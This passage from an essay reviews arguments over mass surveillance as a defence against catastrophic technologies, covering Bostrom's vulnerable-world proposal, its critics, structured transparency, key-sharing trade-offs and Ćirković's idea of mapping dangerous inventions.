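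Some of these effects have been measured. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly in June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Most of the readers who stayed away had presumably done nothing wrong. Andreas Lichter and colleagues found that in areas of East Germany where the Stasi, the secret police, had more informers, people still trusted others less and earned less after reunification. This counts against Bostrom's hope that effective surveillance might make people trust one another more, since they would have less crime to fear. Surveillance by machines might damage friendships less than neighbours who inform, but nobody has tried it for long enough to tell.

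Surveillance can also help a government stay in power. Martin Beraja and colleagues reported in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and that these purchases reduced later protests. If democratic reform depends partly on people being able to organise against their rulers, a much better version of this technology could make a bad government permanent.

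Tabarrok's main argument against the Panopticon sets aside the everyday loss of freedom and holds that it would fail even if preventing catastrophe were all that mattered. A state that had to suppress dangerous technology for ever would have to stay in power for ever, which would give it reason to crush dissent, find scapegoats and block any invention that might enrich its rivals. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself, and the AI would be able to see nearly everything people did and have the authority to send armed officers after them. He adds that a government that can solve a problem may not want to. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, but most rich countries still pay them because farmers are well organised.

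This is a strong objection to trusting a world state with the task indefinitely. It is weaker against a temporary system, or one that separate governments run at home under an agreement. Tabarrok also suggests that vaccines and protective equipment might make the system unnecessary, which could well be true of many real pathogens. But Bostrom's argument concerns a weapon that such protection cannot stop in time. If such a weapon existed, the choice would be between a dangerous government and a very high chance of devastation, and each side is mostly guessing about the outcome it fears.

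Ćirković's worry that repression creates apocalyptic attackers bears on the same choice. He defines totalitarianism broadly, to include both the practices and the ideologies of such regimes. He thinks it can push people towards mass destruction, either because they embrace its cult of death or because they become so disappointed in humanity that they stop caring whether it survives. His example from fiction only partly supports him, because the chief ally of Liu Cixin's embittered astrophysicist is an American billionaire with radical ecological beliefs, who is the product of a free society.

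Ćirković proposes reducing totalitarianism and trying to deradicalize its victims. He hopes that people who hate an oppressive government will often keep enough moral sense to be persuaded. Researchers could test his theory by comparing how often people from repressive and free countries join groups that want mass death, allowing for the fact that repressive governments also hide such groups or stop them early. Even if repression had a large effect, that would not show that surveillance under a democratic government has the same effect.

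### Security for whom

Other critics think the discussion starts from a mistaken idea of security. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, warns that treating dangers to all humanity as matters of national security could make them worse. A government that thinks this way may want to obtain a new weapon before its rivals do. He proposes a framework to protect humankind as a whole through mutual restraint and resilience, carried out mainly by states and global institutions. Restraint could help where governments are the danger, as they are with nuclear weapons. It offers little against a lone attacker, so in that case Sears's framework would depend on resilience, which Bostrom supposes to be inadequate.

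In *Existential security*, a reply to Sears's paper of the same main title, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who would speak for humanity. They fear that a "global security elite" would pursue its own interests in everyone's name, within the existing hierarchy of states. They also distinguish a threat, which leads directly to harm, from a risk, a condition that makes harm possible. Police who deal with threats can stop once the plotter is in prison, but police who deal with risks never finish, because almost any skill or piece of equipment might contribute to a disaster.

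Ćirković thinks that Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures become more repressive only in proportion to the danger. Bostrom's argument supports the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as mass murder, but not surveillance for petty crime or dissent. He also writes, however, that his hypothesis would allow one dominant superpower to impose the solution on everyone else, by methods that need not be fully legitimate. He is describing what would be enough to prevent devastation and does not recommend such a superpower, but it is very close to what Hobson and Corry fear.

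Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, describes a danger that no camera could detect, because nobody would intend it. He thinks that civilization might become so complicated and so finely tuned for efficiency that an unexpected failure eventually brings it down. If a system needs all of its N parts to work, and part i fails with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

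If a system has 50 parts that each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, and any one failure stops it, its chance of failing is about 39 per cent. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could borrow from its neighbours, whereas a modern one may need satellites, computer chips and distant servers, which can fail for thousands of farms at once.

Manheim accepts that this outcome is not certain. New technology might favour robustness, a richer world might spend more on spare capacity, and engineers might learn to spot weaknesses in advance. His hypothesis is still a reason to worry about a Panopticon, which would add one more complicated system that everybody depends on. It would also be a tempting target, because anyone who broke in could see every screen in the world. In 2024 Chinese hackers got into several American telephone companies and reportedly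 reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

### Surveillance that reveals less

A bomb-sniffing dog at an airport searches every bag and reveals almost nothing about the contents except whether they include explosives. Several proposals are meant to limit what large-scale surveillance reveals in the same way.

Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before the system operates, and each official sees only the information his job requires. Cryptography already makes parts of this possible. American investigators once caught a pair of bank robbers by obtaining more than 150,000 telephone numbers from phone masts near the robberies and looking for any that appeared repeatedly. Aaron Segal and colleagues later showed how the police could compare such lists in encrypted form and learn only the numbers that matched. But the police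 could obtain those lists because they knew where and when the robberies had happened, and somebody searching for an unknown plot would have no such lists to start from.

Sharing control also trades safety against speed. Suppose that five bodies each hold part of a key, and that in an emergency each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a separate 10 per cent chance of being out of reach. If any three can unlock the system, there is about a 0.9 per cent chance that corrupt holders could do so by themselves, and the same chance that too few holders can be reached. If all five must agree, there is almost no chance that corrupt holders could unlock it by themselves, but a 41 per cent chance that at least one holder is out of reach and the system fails to start. These figures assume that the bodies are independent. A ruler who could threaten or replace all five would defeat either arrangement.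 Designers would therefore have to show both that the cryptography worked and that the key holders could refuse a determined government.

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could prevent catastrophe while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", where "provable" means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. The system would have to protect people's liberties, many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. He is surprised that Apple, which knows more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, seems to have done so little harm, and he wants to understand why. One likely reason is that Apple can't imprison anyone and its customers can leave. Neither would be true of a compulsory system enforced by police.

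Existing surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight or competition, and have seldom divided the work among bodies with different motives. He finds this encouraging because it leaves plenty of room for improvement. But he also thinks that surveillance tends naturally towards monopoly, which would make competition hard to preserve. He has not published a design. Anyone who does would need to show that the system catches nearly all staged plots by skilled opponents, and that people outside the government can verify the limits on its use. This outside verification would also have to survive the election of a government that wanted to remove it.

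An AI monitor could be designed to examine each recording, report only evidence of a planned catastrophe and erase everything else, so no official could later search the recordings for a rival's affairs or a journalist's sources. This would also remove most of the storage cost. But citizens would have to trust that the tag sent its recordings only to this AI, that nobody had copied them on the way, and that nobody had secretly added protest to the list of catastrophes. Independent engineers might confirm this by inspecting the chips and software at random, much as inspectors would check data centres under an AI treaty, but they would have to inspect billions of devices.

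Erasing recordings can also harm the people it is meant to protect. A man whom the AI wrongly accused might need last week's recording to prove his innocence, but the AI would have erased it. Auditors would also have trouble finding plots the AI had missed. A short delay before deletion would help with both problems, but it would create a small archive worth stealing.

### A map in place of cameras

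Ćirković would rather search for dangerous inventions than for dangerous people. His map of possible technologies would resemble the technology tree in strategy games, a chart showing which inventions make others possible. He thinks researchers could draw a real one because engineers develop technologies in steps, each building on something they already understand. Existing methods include expert surveys, patent analysis, and mathematical techniques that rank options by several conflicting criteria when the information is vague. He expects AI to do more of this work as the calculations grow.

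No existing map comes close to what he wants. One way to test a new one would be to give its makers only what scientists knew in 1930 and see whether they marked the atomic bomb. The novelist H. G. Wells had described atomic warfare in 1914, and Ćirković notes that Wells's book inspired Szilard. Rutherford, who knew far more physics, was still dismissing atomic energy in 1933. Wells was right about the bomb, but a map that relied on novelists in general would have included many weapons that nobody has ever built.

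The mapmakers would therefore face false alarms too. If one line of research in 10,000 led to a devastating weapon, and the map marked all of these but also 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would mark about 100 harmless lines for every dangerous one. Closing them all could deprive the world of many medicines and sources of energy. But specialists could re-examine a suspicious line of research for years before deciding whether to close it, which the police could not do with a suspect who might have a bomb.
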